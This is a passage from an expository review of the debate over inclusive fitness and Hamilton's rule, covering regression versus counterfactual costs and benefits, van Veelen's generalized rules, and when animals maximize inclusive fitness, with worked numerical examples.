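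In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, Nowak and Allen (2015) objected that no real insect lives like this. When r is below one half, most mothers' eggs grow up in other mothers' nests. In a study that Liao and colleagues had cited in support, the highest figure for eggs laid in other nests was 15 per cent. The ancestral species would also have to move its young between nests for no reason, since all the young leave to breed anyway. Nowak and Allen thought it more sensible to ask whether eusociality is more likely to evolve when queens mate once or several times. They also repeated the 2010 argument that relatedness cannot explain which species become eusocial if it is the same in all of them.

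Nowak and Allen are right that the mixing is artificial, but an artificial experiment can still isolate a cause, and this one was meant to change relatedness without changing birth and death rates. They explain that mixing makes eusociality harder to evolve because solitary mothers receive helpers from the pool, while eusocial mothers receive daughters who won't help. Although they don't use the word "relatedness", they are describing low relatedness, because help no longer goes mainly to queens that carry the allele for helping.

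Their objection about queen control is stronger. In that version eusociality evolved even at r = 0, so relatedness was not necessary. Liao and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that eusociality should have evolved most easily in groups of low relatedness if queens had been in control from the start, whereas the evidence on mating puts its origins in families of close relatives. That makes worker control more likely as a general account, though evidence from *Megalopta* suggests that mothers have some control in at least one species.

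In their reply, Queller and colleagues said that Hamilton's rule already implies that costs and benefits decide the outcome when relatedness is held constant. They argued that by the same reasoning one could hold birth and death rates constant and conclude that these are not causes either. They challenged Nowak and Allen to find a reasonable way to lower relatedness without making eusociality harder to evolve when offspring decide for themselves.

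By then the two sides agreed about much of the biology. Nowak and Allen denied that the 2010 paper had dismissed relatedness in general, and Queller and colleagues accepted that other factors decide which of several equally related species becomes eusocial. Both sides accepted models that track births and deaths directly and agreed that genes acting in queens can evolve differently from genes acting in workers. The new results also did not contradict the minimum benefit that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had calculated for a case in which the first worker provides the full advantage.

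They still disagreed about whether to call relatedness a cause. Queller and colleagues wanted Nowak and Allen to say outright that higher relatedness is crucial to the evolution of eusociality. Nowak and Allen thought that a single number could not fully describe who lives near whom, who helps whom and who competes with whom. They also thought that two ways of lowering relatedness could have different effects.

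## 2013 to 2025: Whether a rule that always holds explains anything

Both sides accept that the regression form of Hamilton's rule, which supports the 137 scientists' claim of full generality, always gives the correct direction of selection. In *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) argue that it does so only because its inputs already contain the answer. To calculate the slopes b and c, a biologist needs to know which animals carry the allele, which animals they interact with, and how many descendants each one leaves. That information is already enough to tell whether the allele has become more common.

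The slopes also may not hold for the same species under other conditions. Allen and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler on *Escherichia coli* bacteria, some of which produced a substance that the population needed to resist an antibiotic. The experimenters concluded that measuring b, c and r was not enough to predict what would happen if the population's structure or the bacteria's biochemistry changed.

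### Jealous animals that look like helpers

Users of the regression form often read the signs of b and c as a description of behaviour. They call a trait costly help if both are positive, and spite if b is negative and c is positive. Allen and colleagues invent three traits for which this reading is wrong. In one example, a jealous animal seeks out a thriving partner and attacks it. The attacker loses its only offspring, and the victim has 4 offspring instead of 5.

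Put one such pair in a population of ten, where the other eight animals live in peaceful pairs:

| | Animals | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|
| Jealous attacker | 1 | 0 |
| Victim | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 8 | 1 |

The baseline is 1 offspring. The attacker has 1 fewer, so c is 1. The victim, whose partner is jealous, has 3 more, so b is 3. These values fit all ten animals exactly. The attack leaves the partner with 1 fewer offspring, but on the usual reading of b and c, a jealous animal gives up 1 offspring so that its partner can have 3 more. This happens because the regression compares the victim with animals that were never going to have more than 1 offspring, rather than with the 5 offspring the victim would have had if left alone.

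The rule still gives the correct direction. The jealous animal has no jealous partner, while one in nine of the others does, so r is −1/9 and rb − c is −4/3. This matches the difference in offspring, since the jealous animal has 0 and the others average 4/3.

The opposite error occurs with a nurse, which gives up half an offspring to help a struggling partner go from none to half an offspring. If everyone else has one offspring, the fitted benefit is −0.5, so nursing looks like spite. The third trait, the hanger-on, affects nobody's offspring. A hanger-on joins successful partners, as a young wasp might stay at a thriving nest in the hope of inheriting it, and the regression attributes their success to the hanger-on.

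The examples are artificial, but field biologists can easily run into the same problem. If birds with helpers raise more chicks, that may be because of the help, or because helpers prefer good territories.

The fitted cost can mislead even when animals don't choose their partners. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Okasha and Martens (2016) find that the cost of a social act, as a hypothetical experiment would measure it, differs from the slope. The two also differ in the example of siblings who get a bonus when both help. When a tenth of the population helped, the fitted cost was 0.85, but a helper prevented from helping would gain 0.78 offspring on average, and a non-helper made to help would lose 0.98. Okasha and Martens explore whether R. A. Fisher's older idea of the average effect of substituting one allele for another could give the slope a causal meaning.

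### A rule that no data could contradict

Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017), in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions*, add that nobody can test the regression form. They argue that its b and c depend on the change they are supposed to predict, so no observation could count against it. In the abstract of a Broad Institute talk, *Hamilton's rule makes no prediction and cannot be tested empirically*, Nowak describes the rule as a relationship among slopes that holds for any suitable data and is not specific to biology.

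For example, suppose we record the rent of every flat in a street, whether it has a balcony, and whether the flat next door has one. Let r measure how far balconies tend to be next to each other, let b be the fitted effect on rent of a neighbour's balcony, and let −c be the fitted effect of a flat's own. Flats with balconies will then have a higher average rent than flats without exactly when rb > c. This rule follows from how r, b and c are calculated, so it is not a discovery about balconies.

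This matters for fieldwork because about a dozen studies had set out to test Hamilton's rule. According to van Veelen's *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), a typical study takes a behaviour that already exists, estimates b and c by regression, and, if rb > c, reports that the rule holds. But if b and c are regression slopes, the rule cannot fail, so such a study does not test it.

The alternative is to define b and c counterfactually, by comparing what happens when an animal acts with what would have happened if it hadn't. The jealous animal's b is then −1, as it should be. This version of the rule can fail when effects are not additive, so it can be tested, but van Veelen concludes that the existing studies don't test it either. The criticism applies less to comparisons between species, like the one by Hughes and colleagues of how often females mate, because they test whether relatedness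 matters and don't need estimates of b and c.

### What the defenders claim for the slopes

Some defenders reply that they never meant to infer anything from the slopes. In *The genetical theory of kin selection* (2011), Gardner, West and Wild used the regression form to defend the generality of Hamilton's rule. They thought much of the confusion came from researchers mistaking a model's parameters, such as the payoffs in a game, for the b and c of the rule. They also denied that writing down covariances in a theory amounts to a statistical analysis. They preferred to imagine nature as the statistician, measuring the effects of genes by least squares and changing the population accordingly.

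The analogy has some merit, since the slopes do give the correct average success of an allele's carriers. But van Veelen thinks it explains nothing, because nature cannot analyse data. Statisticians use least squares because, under certain conditions, it is the best way to estimate an unknown relationship from noisy data. Theorists who have made up a model already know the relationship, so van Veelen sees no reason for them to replace it with a straight line.

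In 2015 Rousset, a critic of the 2010 paper, defended the slopes in more technical terms. According to van Veelen, Rousset wrote that "neither data nor inferences are considered here" and argued that the regression is not misspecified, meaning that it does not use the wrong kind of formula, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the variables in the formula. Van Veelen answers that least squares guarantees this for any formula with a constant, so no such formula could be wrong by this standard. In the sibling example, the errors are uncorrelated with whether an animal helps and with whether its partner helps, but they are correlated with whether both help, which the formula leaves out.

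Birch accepts most of the criticism and defends the rule anyway. In a US presidential election, a candidate wins by getting more than 269 votes in the electoral college. A state-by-state breakdown neither predicts nor causes the national result, because it is the same result in finer detail. Birch thinks the regression form is a breakdown of this kind, and that it is valuable as a way of sorting explanations for why a trait spread:

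| Fitted values | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|
| c is zero or positive, and rb is positive and larger than c | Benefits to relatives outweigh any cost to the actor |
| c is negative, and rb is zero or negative | The actor itself benefits |
| c is negative, and rb is positive | Both the actor and its relatives benefit |
| rb is no larger than c | Something other than selection between individuals must be involved, such as chance, migration or mutation |

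If a trait lowers its carriers' own lifetime reproduction, selection can only have favoured it through its effects on relatives. A biologist then knows to look for whatever makes social partners genetically similar, such as kin recognition, a tendency to stay near the place of birth, or, in microbes, genes that move between cells. For predictions, Birch recommends the weak-selection version of the rule instead.

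Birch does not think the 2013 counterexamples undermine this use. In the hanger-on case, rb equals c, so the scheme correctly implies that any spread of the trait must have a cause other than selection.

A variant of the jealous animals example is harder to deal with. It has 150 animals in pairs, 30 of them jealous. A third of the jealous animals and a third of the others are thriving. Without attacks, thriving animals would have 5 offspring each and the rest would have 1. Every jealous animal that isn't thriving is paired with a thriving one and attacks it, and this time the attacker gains 1 offspring while the victim loses 1. Half of the 20 victims also carry the allele for jealousy.

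Carriers average 2.67 offspring and non-carriers 2.25, so the allele spreads. It does so because attacking benefits the attacker, even though some of the victims are carriers too. But the regression gives r = 0.58, b = 1.53 and c = 0.47, which puts jealousy in the first row of the table, as a costly trait that spreads because relatives benefit. Birch warns against reading b and c as direct causal influences. If biologists follow this advice, however, they cannot assume that the table classifies traits by cause as well as by statistical pattern.

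Birch suggested that critics would do better to propose a more illuminating breakdown of selection than to look for counterexamples. One existing alternative divides selection into within-group and between-group parts, but Price's version requires the population to consist of separate groups. Van Veelen proposed another breakdown in 2025.

### One rule for each model

Van Veelen had already shown in the 2018 article that several Hamilton's rules can hold for the same population. Suppose a helper gives up 1 offspring so that a full sibling can have 1.2 more and a cousin 4.8 more. With relatedness of ½ and ⅛, the balance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so helping spreads. If a biologist leaves cousins out of the regression, the fitted benefit to siblings is 1.6 and the fitted cost is 0.6, so the balance is still 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Both rules are correct, but only the first uses the actual cost and benefits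 of helping.

In the 2025 *eLife* paper, van Veelen generalizes this point. A biologist can add any terms, such as squares or products, to the formula for an animal's number of offspring and still get the direction of selection right, as long as the formula includes a constant and a linear effect of the animal's own genes. The errors then drop out of Price's equation, as they do in the familiar version. Each formula gives its own version of Hamilton's rule. All the versions are equally general, so generality is no reason to prefer the familiar one.

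If the formula leaves out the partner, the rule no longer involves relatives and is just that an allele spreads when its carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. This is always true, even of altruism, but biologists don't use it for altruism because it hides why the allele spreads, which is that carriers tend to receive more help. Van Veelen argues that the familiar rule has the same fault because it hides any bonus that two helpers produce together. I think this is the strongest argument in the paper, because defending the familiar rule for its generality would also justify ignoring relatives.

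To show what a badly chosen formula does, van Veelen simulated 2,500 parents at each of 11 levels of a trait p, from 0 to 1, with an expected 1 + p² offspring each. A formula with both p and p² recovered this curve well, with coefficients of 0.04 for p and 0.94 for p², compared with true values of 0 and 1. A straight line fitted to the same data had a slope of 0.984, although the true coefficient of p was 0. Statisticians call this misspecification, because the straight line lacks the p² term in the true relationship. Including an unnecessary term did little harm by comparison. When the true relationship was a straight line, the fitted coefficient of p² was −0.016.

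The slope of 0.984 is also specific to that population. It is close to 1 because the parents' levels are spread evenly around 0.5. If they were spread evenly around 0.25, the best-fitting line would have a slope of about 0.5, even though the trait had the same effect on each animal. Van Veelen treats coefficients that change with the population's make-up as a sign that the model is misspecified.

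### The quadratic rule

Social behaviour can have curved effects too. Some help may be useful to an animal while more of it is useless or even harmful. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's paper by the first author of the 2013 critique, gives the rule for this case. If a partner that helps at level q changes an animal's number of offspring by b₀₁q + b₀₂q², more help evolves when

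b₀₁r₀₁ + b₀₂r₀₂ > c

Here b₀₁ is the linear part of the benefit and b₀₂ is the part that makes it curve. The first relatedness, r₀₁, is the usual measure, the slope of the partner's level of help on the animal's own. The second, r₀₂, is the slope of the square of the partner's level on the animal's own.

Take pairs of full siblings, with b₀₁ = 3, b₀₂ = −2 and c = 0.7. An animal then benefits most from a partner that helps at level 0.75. The usual relatedness is ½. If levels of help are spread evenly around their average, r₀₂ happens to equal that average, so the two rules compare as follows:

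| Average level of help | Quadratic rule: b₀₁r₀₁ + b₀₂r₀₂ | Familiar rule: fitted b | Familiar rule: rb | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | increases |
| 0.4 | 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | stays level |
| 0.6 | 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | declines |

Both rules are right in all three populations. In the quadratic rule, the benefits stay at 3 and −2, and only r₀₂ changes. In the familiar rule, b falls from 2.2 to 0.6, although a given amount of help has the same effect throughout.

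Other terms work the same way. For a bonus that depends on both partners, the extra term is b₁₁r₁₁, and adding it gives the rule Queller proposed in 1985.

Allen acknowledges that the new method, like the old one, does not predict the outcome of selection, because the biologist must supply that outcome first. Its advantage is that the coefficients describe the interaction, so a biologist willing to make further assumptions can use them to make a forecast. Someone who had measured 3, −2 and 0.7 in the first population could calculate that help should level off at an average of 0.4, provided that the curve and the family structure stay the same. The fitted benefit of 2.2 would not be enough for this calculation.

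Van Veelen therefore wants field biologists to find out how offspring numbers depend on behaviour in each species, rather than ask whether Hamilton's rule holds. That would be more informative but would require much more data.

### Three reviewers

The three reviews that *eLife* published of van Veelen's paper show how far apart specialists still were. The first reviewer thought the paper might be a big step towards reconciliation, because one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. But the reviewer doubted that many people would use that version, because field biologists rarely estimate even the three quantities in the classical rule, and theorists can solve complicated models without separating benefits from relatedness. Van Veelen welcomed the talk of reconciliation but denied having changed position, pointing to earlier papers that had set out when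 the classical rule works.

The second reviewer largely agreed with the mathematics but wanted the paper to separate description from inference. In the reviewer's view, the slopes at first only describe one population, so nobody needs to test whether a straight line is appropriate. But anyone who calls the slopes "benefit" and "cost" or uses them to make predictions is making a claim about causes or other populations, and needs to show that the data support their formula. This seems the best way to settle the dispute with Gardner, West, Wild and Rousset, who can keep their exact rule as long as they don't also use it to make claims about how animals affect one another.

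The second reviewer also objected to the idea of a "true" model behind a real population. Van Veelen replied that statistics makes no sense unless some process generates the data, and that theorists don't have this problem because they know which model they wrote down.

The third reviewer dismissed the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already fully general and exact, so adding curves to improve its fit was pointless, and predicting that the paper would change no minds. But van Veelen repeatedly says that the familiar rule is exact, and uses "general" in a second sense, to describe the range of formulas one can choose from. In the final round of review, the second reviewer agreed with van Veelen on this point, while the third did not comment on the revised version.

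In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says that the result "doesn't just close the debate" but also provides a better framework. The third review suggests that the debate is still open. The paper also covers only when a trait spreads, not whether individuals maximize anything.

### Cooperators and cheaters in a soil bacterium

The third reviewer also complained that the idea was old, because smith, Van Dyken and Zee had published *A generalization of Hamilton's rule for the evolution of microbial cooperation* in 2010. They studied *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that cooperates in large groups. They mixed cooperators and cheaters at six frequencies, measured how well each type did, and fitted a version of Hamilton's rule with extra terms for curvature. The relationship between the bacteria's success and the share of cooperators was strongly non-linear.

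Wu, van Veelen and colleagues argued in 2013 that much of the curvature in the *Myxococcus* results came from how the experimenters had measured success. Suppose a strain multiplies 1-fold without cooperators, 10-fold when half the group cooperates, and 100-fold when everyone does. These multiples form a steep curve when plotted, but their logarithms, which are the growth rates, form a straight line. The experimental results were close to straight when plotted as growth rates. Wu and colleagues also objected that the 2010 analysis estimated more coefficients than six frequencies can support, and that the coefficients depended on the type of curve the experimenters had chosen.

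In 2013, Wu and colleagues concluded that the experiment might not need a generalized rule. Van Veelen now considers this a mistake. If costs and benefits were additive, the lines for cooperators and cheaters would be parallel as well as straight, because an extra cooperator in the group would help both types equally. The measured lines were not parallel, so the familiar rule does not fully account for the results. Their slopes suggest that cooperation becomes less advantageous as it becomes more common, which could maintain a stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters even if the bacteria met at random.

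## 2014 to 2021: When individuals do and do not maximize inclusive fitness

The versions of Hamilton's rule described so far, including van Veelen's, give conditions for a trait to spread but don't specify what an animal is adapted to do. When effects are additive, it is easy to get from one to the other, because helping spreads if rb − c is positive, and rb − c is also what an animal adds to its inclusive fitness by helping, whatever its partner does. With synergy, the b and c of the regression form change as the trait becomes more common, but Okasha and Martens argue that a goal has to stay the same. Otherwise, saying that organisms pursue it would be trivial, since any behaviour fits a goal that biologists can rewrite in every generation.

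Okasha and Martens therefore looked for a goal that depends only on the payoffs and on relatedness, r. They compared a population of animals that inherit either helping or not helping with two rational players who choose whether to help, each trying to maximize some quantity. Game theory predicts that the players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If the equilibria match the outcomes of selection, the animals behave as if they were maximizing that quantity. When effects are additive, the two match if each player maximizes its own payoff plus r times its partner's, but not if it maximizes personal fitness.

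### What an agent would choose and what selection favours

With synergy, individuals do not maximize even this quantity. In the earlier example of full siblings, a helper gives up 1 offspring, its sibling gains 1.5, and each gains an extra 0.4 if both help. The table shows an animal's own payoff plus half of its sibling's.

| | Sibling helps | Sibling doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Animal helps | 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 | −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 |
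| Animal doesn't help | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| Gain from helping | 0.35 | −0.25 |

An agent that wants to maximize this sum should help if its sibling will help, and otherwise not. If it expects help with probability p, it should help when

rb − c + dp(1 + r) > 0

The agent would help only if 0.6p − 0.25 > 0, so p must be more than about 42 per cent. But an allele that makes its carriers always help spreads once more than 25 per cent of the population carries it. If 30 per cent carry it, the agent would refuse to help, because helping would lose it 0.07, but selection would favour helping, because carriers leave 0.01 more offspring than non-carriers.

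The two thresholds differ because relatedness has two effects and the agent allows for only one. The agent cares about its sibling's offspring, but it assumes that its sibling will help 30 per cent of the time regardless of what the agent does. In the population, animals that help are more likely to have a sibling that helps. A carrier's sibling helps 65 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a non-carrier's, so carriers get the bonus more than twice as often as the agent expects.

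The agent can also help when the allele would not spread. If b is 1.3 instead of 1.5, the agent helps when p is above 58 per cent, but the allele spreads only when p is above 75 per cent.

The mismatch is more troublesome for field biologists when two helpers interfere with each other. Let b be 2.5 and d be −0.4. The thresholds are again 25 and 42 per cent, but helping now pays below them rather than above. Selection therefore produces a stable population in which a quarter of the animals help. An agent that expected help a quarter of the time would increase the sum of its own payoff and half its sibling's by 0.1 if it helped. So three quarters of these animals are not maximizing that sum, even though the population is at an evolutionary equilibrium. Okasha and Martens conclude that a behaviour can be adaptive without maximizing it.

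Okasha and Martens did find a quantity, from a 1979 paper by Grafen, that works throughout this game. It is a weighted average of the payoff the animal would get if its partner acted as it does (weight r) and the payoff it gets given its partner's actual behaviour (weight 1 − r). In the original example, with b = 1.5 and d = 0.4, helping is worth 0.15 if the sibling helps and −0.05 if it doesn't, so the agent helps when the frequency of helping is above 25 per cent, as selection favours. They leave open whether the result extends to larger groups or more realistic genetics.

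Levin and Grafen reject this quantity as a goal because it is just neighbour-modulated fitness in a two-player game. An animal that maximized it would behave as if its decision to help made its sibling more likely to help.

### Who gets the credit for a shared bonus

In *There is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual*, Allen and Nowak (2016) make the more basic objection that Hamilton's way of assigning credit fails when effects are not additive. When two siblings both help, they have 0.8 extra offspring between them, and either could have prevented all of this gain by not helping. If each gets credit for the full 0.8, the same offspring are counted twice. Biologists could split the credit evenly, but Hamilton's definition includes no rule for doing so. Okasha and Martens avoid the problem by adding up whole payoffs without assigning them to whoever caused them.

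Allen and Nowak report that six recent publications, some of them by proponents of inclusive fitness, agree with them that, in general, individuals have no inclusive fitness and selection does not lead them to maximize it. Levin and Grafen (2019) also concede that inclusive fitness is "undefined to the extent that fitness effects are strictly nonadditive". The remaining disagreement is about how far real cases depart from additivity, and it matters whether one looks at the effects of behaviour or of the alleles that influence it.

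### Alleles that change the odds slightly

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, argue that the effects of alleles can be nearly additive even when the payoffs from behaviour are not. They assume that animals can mix behaviours, helping on some occasions and not on others, and that alleles can change the proportions.

Return to the original example, but suppose that every animal helps with probability p, and that a rare mutation raises this probability by 0.01. For a carrier, the mutation has these effects:

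- It helps on one more occasion in a hundred, which costs it 0.01 × 1.
- On a share p of those occasions its sibling helps too, so it gains a bonus of 0.01 × 0.4p.
- With probability ½ its sibling also has the mutation. The sibling's extra help then gives the carrier 0.01 × 1.5, plus a bonus of 0.01 × 0.4p.

The total is

0.01 × [−1 + 0.4p + ½(1.5 + 0.4p)] = 0.01 × (0.6p − 0.25)

The expression in the last brackets is the same as the agent's own calculation, so the threshold for selection is now also 42 per cent. The total leaves out only cases where two siblings with the mutation both give their extra help at once, which add ½ × 0.4 × 0.01², or 0.00002 offspring. If everyone helps 30 per cent of the time, carriers have about 0.0007 fewer offspring and the mutation disappears. Relatedness still determines how much a sibling's offspring count, but it no longer makes carriers noticeably more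 likely to get the bonus.

When helpers interfere with each other, small mutations also change the outcome. With b = 2.5 and d = −0.4, small mutations lead to a population in which every animal helps about 42 per cent of the time. If animals can only be born helpers or non-helpers, the population settles at 25 per cent helpers. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the animals behave as the agent would only in the first population.

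Levin and Grafen also change Hamilton's definition by comparing an animal's behaviour with the usual behaviour in the population, rather than with having no social interactions, as Hamilton did. An animal's inclusive fitness is then its own payoff against a typical partner, plus r times the difference that its unusual behaviour makes to that partner's payoff. In this setting, the formula looks just like folk inclusive fitness. Any bonus counts towards the inclusive fitness of the animal that departs from the norm.

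They complain that Okasha and Martens tested a "simple-weighted sum" of payoffs rather than inclusive fitness. This is fair as a point about definitions. But the two formulas differ only by r times what the partner would have had anyway. That amount is the same whatever the animal does, so an agent would make the same choices with either formula. The small changes in probability, not the new definition, restore maximization.

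Levin and Grafen also address a model of animals living in many groups linked by migration. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) had found no simple goal that works in general for individuals in this model. Under weak selection, the animals act as if they cared about their own payoff, about what the group would get if everyone behaved as they do, and about doing better than their neighbours. Levin and Grafen show that the same animals maximize inclusive fitness if they can mix behaviours, though their proof covers only animals with one copy of each gene.

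Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine which quantity individuals maximize. Levin and Grafen prefer inclusive fitness partly because of their argument about control and partly because field biologists can estimate it without knowing the animals' genes. Suppose that among pairs of siblings, animals that help average 1 offspring, those that receive help average 5, and the rest average 2. Then c is about 1 and b about 3, so helping should spread. A simple count of offspring would suggest the opposite, because helpers have the fewest. The count is misleading because many animals that received help carry the same allele as the helpers but had no occasion to help, and identifying them would require genetic data.

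The estimate is still wrong if helpers choose partners that would have done well anyway. Allen, Nowak and Wilson illustrated this problem with jealous animals. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that such studies take maximization as a working assumption. To test it, biologists would need genetic information they usually lack.

### The conditions for individual maximization

In *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2020) give the most careful statement of when individuals do so. They consider uninvadable populations, in which any mutant that appears will die out. Their model has many groups of fixed size, some migration between groups, and different classes of animals, such as queens and workers.

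In any uninvadable population of this kind, a form of inclusive fitness is at its maximum, however strong selection is and however complicated the trait. But this form is a property of the average carrier of an allele in a given class. No individual can control it, because it depends on how often carriers live near other carriers, which depends on what happened to their ancestors. For example, an allele that makes animals defend their group may help more carriers survive there, so that carriers in later generations have more carriers around them.

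For individuals to behave as if each were maximizing its own inclusive fitness, Lehmann and Rousset need further conditions:

- Selection is weak, either because mutations change behaviour only slightly or because the behaviour has little effect on fitness. Relatedness is then almost the same as it would be without selection, and biologists can calculate it from family trees.
- The population is at or near an uninvadable state.
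- Animals do not recognize relatives by genetic cues. They can still treat sisters and cousins differently, if the model puts sisters and cousins in separate classes.
- All the other animals are already maximizing their inclusive fitness.

The proof also assumes that all animals have the same genotype for the trait before a mutant appears. This excludes stable mixtures of alleles, although Lehmann and Rousset expect that the result could be extended to them.

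Dividing animals into classes makes it possible to say what a sterile worker maximizes. In one of Lehmann and Rousset's examples, each queen mates once and produces a worker that increases the colony's output. The worker has no offspring whatever she does, so her personal fitness can't show that selection acts on her behaviour. A male has offspring, but in this example his behaviour doesn't affect how many. Inclusive fitness for each class gives the right answer in both cases, because it rises when the worker helps more and doesn't respond to the male's behaviour. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had avoided the question in 2010 by treating workers as parts of the queen.

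The condition about uninvadable states affects how to read field data. In 2014 Andrew Bourke reviewed studies that had estimated rb − c for social behaviour, and found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset point out that rb − c should be close to zero in a population at equilibrium, so this result need not count against the theory. In the example with b = 2.5 and d = −0.4, when everyone helps 42 per cent of the time, an additional act of help costs the helper 1.17 offspring on average and gives its sibling 2.33. Multiplied by the siblings' relatedness of one half, the benefit equals the cost, so there is nothing to gain from helping more or less, even though these animals would not help at all if they were unrelated.

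Lehmann and Rousset therefore recommend looking at rb on its own to see how much relatedness matters. They suggest Bourke's results may even be evidence that populations are near equilibrium. That is possible, but estimates should also be near zero if the behaviour has little effect on anyone.

### Maximizing while average fitness falls

As Grafen had pointed out, individuals can do as well as possible, given what others do, without average fitness rising over time. Suppose all the animals in the same example always help at first, which leaves each of them 1.1 offspring better off than if nobody helped. Mutants that help a little less do better, because two helpers get in each other's way. Helping declines until everyone helps 42 per cent of the time, and by then the average gain has fallen to 0.56 offspring.

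Counting relatives does not change this, since an animal's own gain plus half its sibling's falls from 1.65 to 0.83. At the end, no animal can increase its inclusive fitness by behaving differently, even though the average has fallen by about half. Hamilton's theorem that average inclusive fitness rises does not apply here because it assumes additive effects.

Average fitness also cannot keep rising in nature because, as Lehmann and Rousset note, crowding limits population size. In the long run, the average animal can leave only enough surviving offspring to replace itself. A mutation that makes its first carriers better at finding food gives them an advantage only until the whole population has it.

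### Why useful mutations might be small

These results for individuals depend on weak selection, which Birch defends by appealing to Hamilton's belief in gradual adaptation. Hamilton followed R. A. Fisher, who compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. Someone who doesn't know which way to turn the knob has an even chance of improving the focus with a tiny turn. But if the right position is one millimetre away, moving the knob more than two millimetres in either direction makes the focus worse. A large random change is even less likely to help when someone has to adjust many knobs at once, and mutations are similar because they often affect many parts of an organism.

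Birch adds that inclusive fitness provides a consistent standard of improvement throughout such a process. Selection might first make a bird better at feeding itself, then make it bring more food to its relatives, and later reduce the effort this takes. All three changes increase the bird's inclusive fitness, even though the second lowers its own number of offspring and the other two may do nothing for its relatives.

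Biologists still debate how large the effects of useful mutations are. Motoo Kimura argued that chance often eliminates mutations with slight effects, so those that spread tend to have larger effects than Fisher thought. H. Allen Orr later showed that the first steps towards an optimum tend to be large and the later ones smaller. If so, inclusive fitness should describe the refinement of an adaptation better than its origin.

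A large mutation can also spread where no small one would. Suppose the siblings with b = 1.5 now have a bonus of 0.6, and nobody helps. A mutation for occasional helping disappears, because the helper loses 1 with each act and the sibling's gain counts for only 0.75. These animals therefore maximize their inclusive fitness by not helping. But a mutation that makes its carriers help more than 83 per cent of the time spreads even when it is rare, because siblings that both carry it get the bonus often enough to cover their losses.

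The approximation fails when a mutation makes the behaviour much more likely and the payoffs are far from additive. Sterile workers may have originated through such a mutation, if one worker was little use without a second. But an act can have drastic consequences without causing this problem. A mutation that keeps one daughter in a thousand at home for life makes staying only slightly more likely, even though that daughter never breeds.

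Levin and Grafen advise field biologists to watch for relatives that tend to perform the same unusual action on the same occasion. They expect this mostly in bacteria, where a single gene is more likely to determine a whole behaviour. They also warn about populations whose environment has changed recently, since these may be far from equilibrium.

When animals can't mix behaviours as the theory assumes, Levin and Grafen guess that the population will often still end up as close as it can to the predicted behaviour. The example with b = 2.5 and d = −0.4 is an exception, because a mixture of 42 per cent helpers is possible but selection leads to 25 per cent. They also suspect that such errors depend on genetic details and aren't evidence for a better maximand. The agent's errors are consistent with this, since it helped too little when b was 1.5 and too much when b was 1.3.

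Birch does not think theory can show that organisms generally come close to maximizing inclusive fitness. A changing environment, chance and the genetics of a trait can stop improvement early or prevent it from starting. He accepts inclusive fitness as the standard for judging whether a small change is an improvement, but regards the claim that a particular population has reached the maximum as a conjecture biologists have to test.

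## 2019 to 2026: The proposal to replace Hamilton's definition and the reply

Levin, Grafen, Lehmann and Rousset worked out when individuals maximize some version of Hamilton's inclusive fitness. In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2019) argue that individuals instead maximize folk inclusive fitness. This is the number of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to others' help, plus its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Grafen had shown in 1982 that this definition counts offspring twice, but many textbooks kept teaching it. Fromhage and Jennions think theorists should adopt the textbook definition.

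### The genome's majority interest

Their argument starts with conflicts between genes in the same body. Usually each of an animal's two copies of a gene gets into half of its sperm or eggs. Some genes get into more than half, and can spread this way even if the animal has fewer offspring. Most of the animal's other genes then leave fewer copies, so selection favours mutations elsewhere in the genome that restore equal shares. In 1977 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members combine to suppress any member that harms the rest. Fromhage and Jennions apply this idea to adaptation in general. Because complex traits need contributions from many genes over a long time, Fromhage and Jennions expect organisms to end up with traits that benefit the majority of their genes.

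To work out what suits the majority, they imagine a "reference gene" with four properties:

- The animal in question carries it.
- It is rare in the population, which makes its copies easier to count.
- It follows the normal rules of inheritance, so it can't gain by cheating other genes.
- It rarely or never has any effect, so it hardly ever makes two relatives behave alike.

An animal is good at spreading its genes if many copies of the reference gene exist because of it. Suppose it has four offspring and enables a full sibling to raise two more. On average it passes on ½ × 4 = 2 copies through its own offspring and ½ × ½ × 2 = ½ through its sibling's. The total, 2.5, is half its folk inclusive fitness of 5. This ratio is one half for every animal in an outbreeding species with two copies of each gene, so the behaviour that best spreads the reference gene also maximizes folk inclusive fitness.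 All four offspring count, even if neighbours fed some of them, because each is equally likely to carry the gene.

### The mirror effect

In Grafen's example of double counting, with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the folk measure favours a helping allele that is disappearing. Fromhage and Jennions accept this and attribute it to what they call the mirror effect, in which relatives that share an active gene tend to behave alike, so helpers tend to have helpful siblings. They would instead compare a helper with the same animal, among the same siblings, if something had prevented it from helping. It would receive help worth 0.75 offspring in both cases. By helping, it loses 1 offspring and gains the equivalent of 0.75 through its siblings, so its score falls by 0.25, which correctly implies that selection is against helping.

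The mirror effect almost disappears if a gene is active in only one carrier in a hundred, because two siblings then rarely help at the same time. It also disappears if the gene is active in only one of two siblings, such as the older one.

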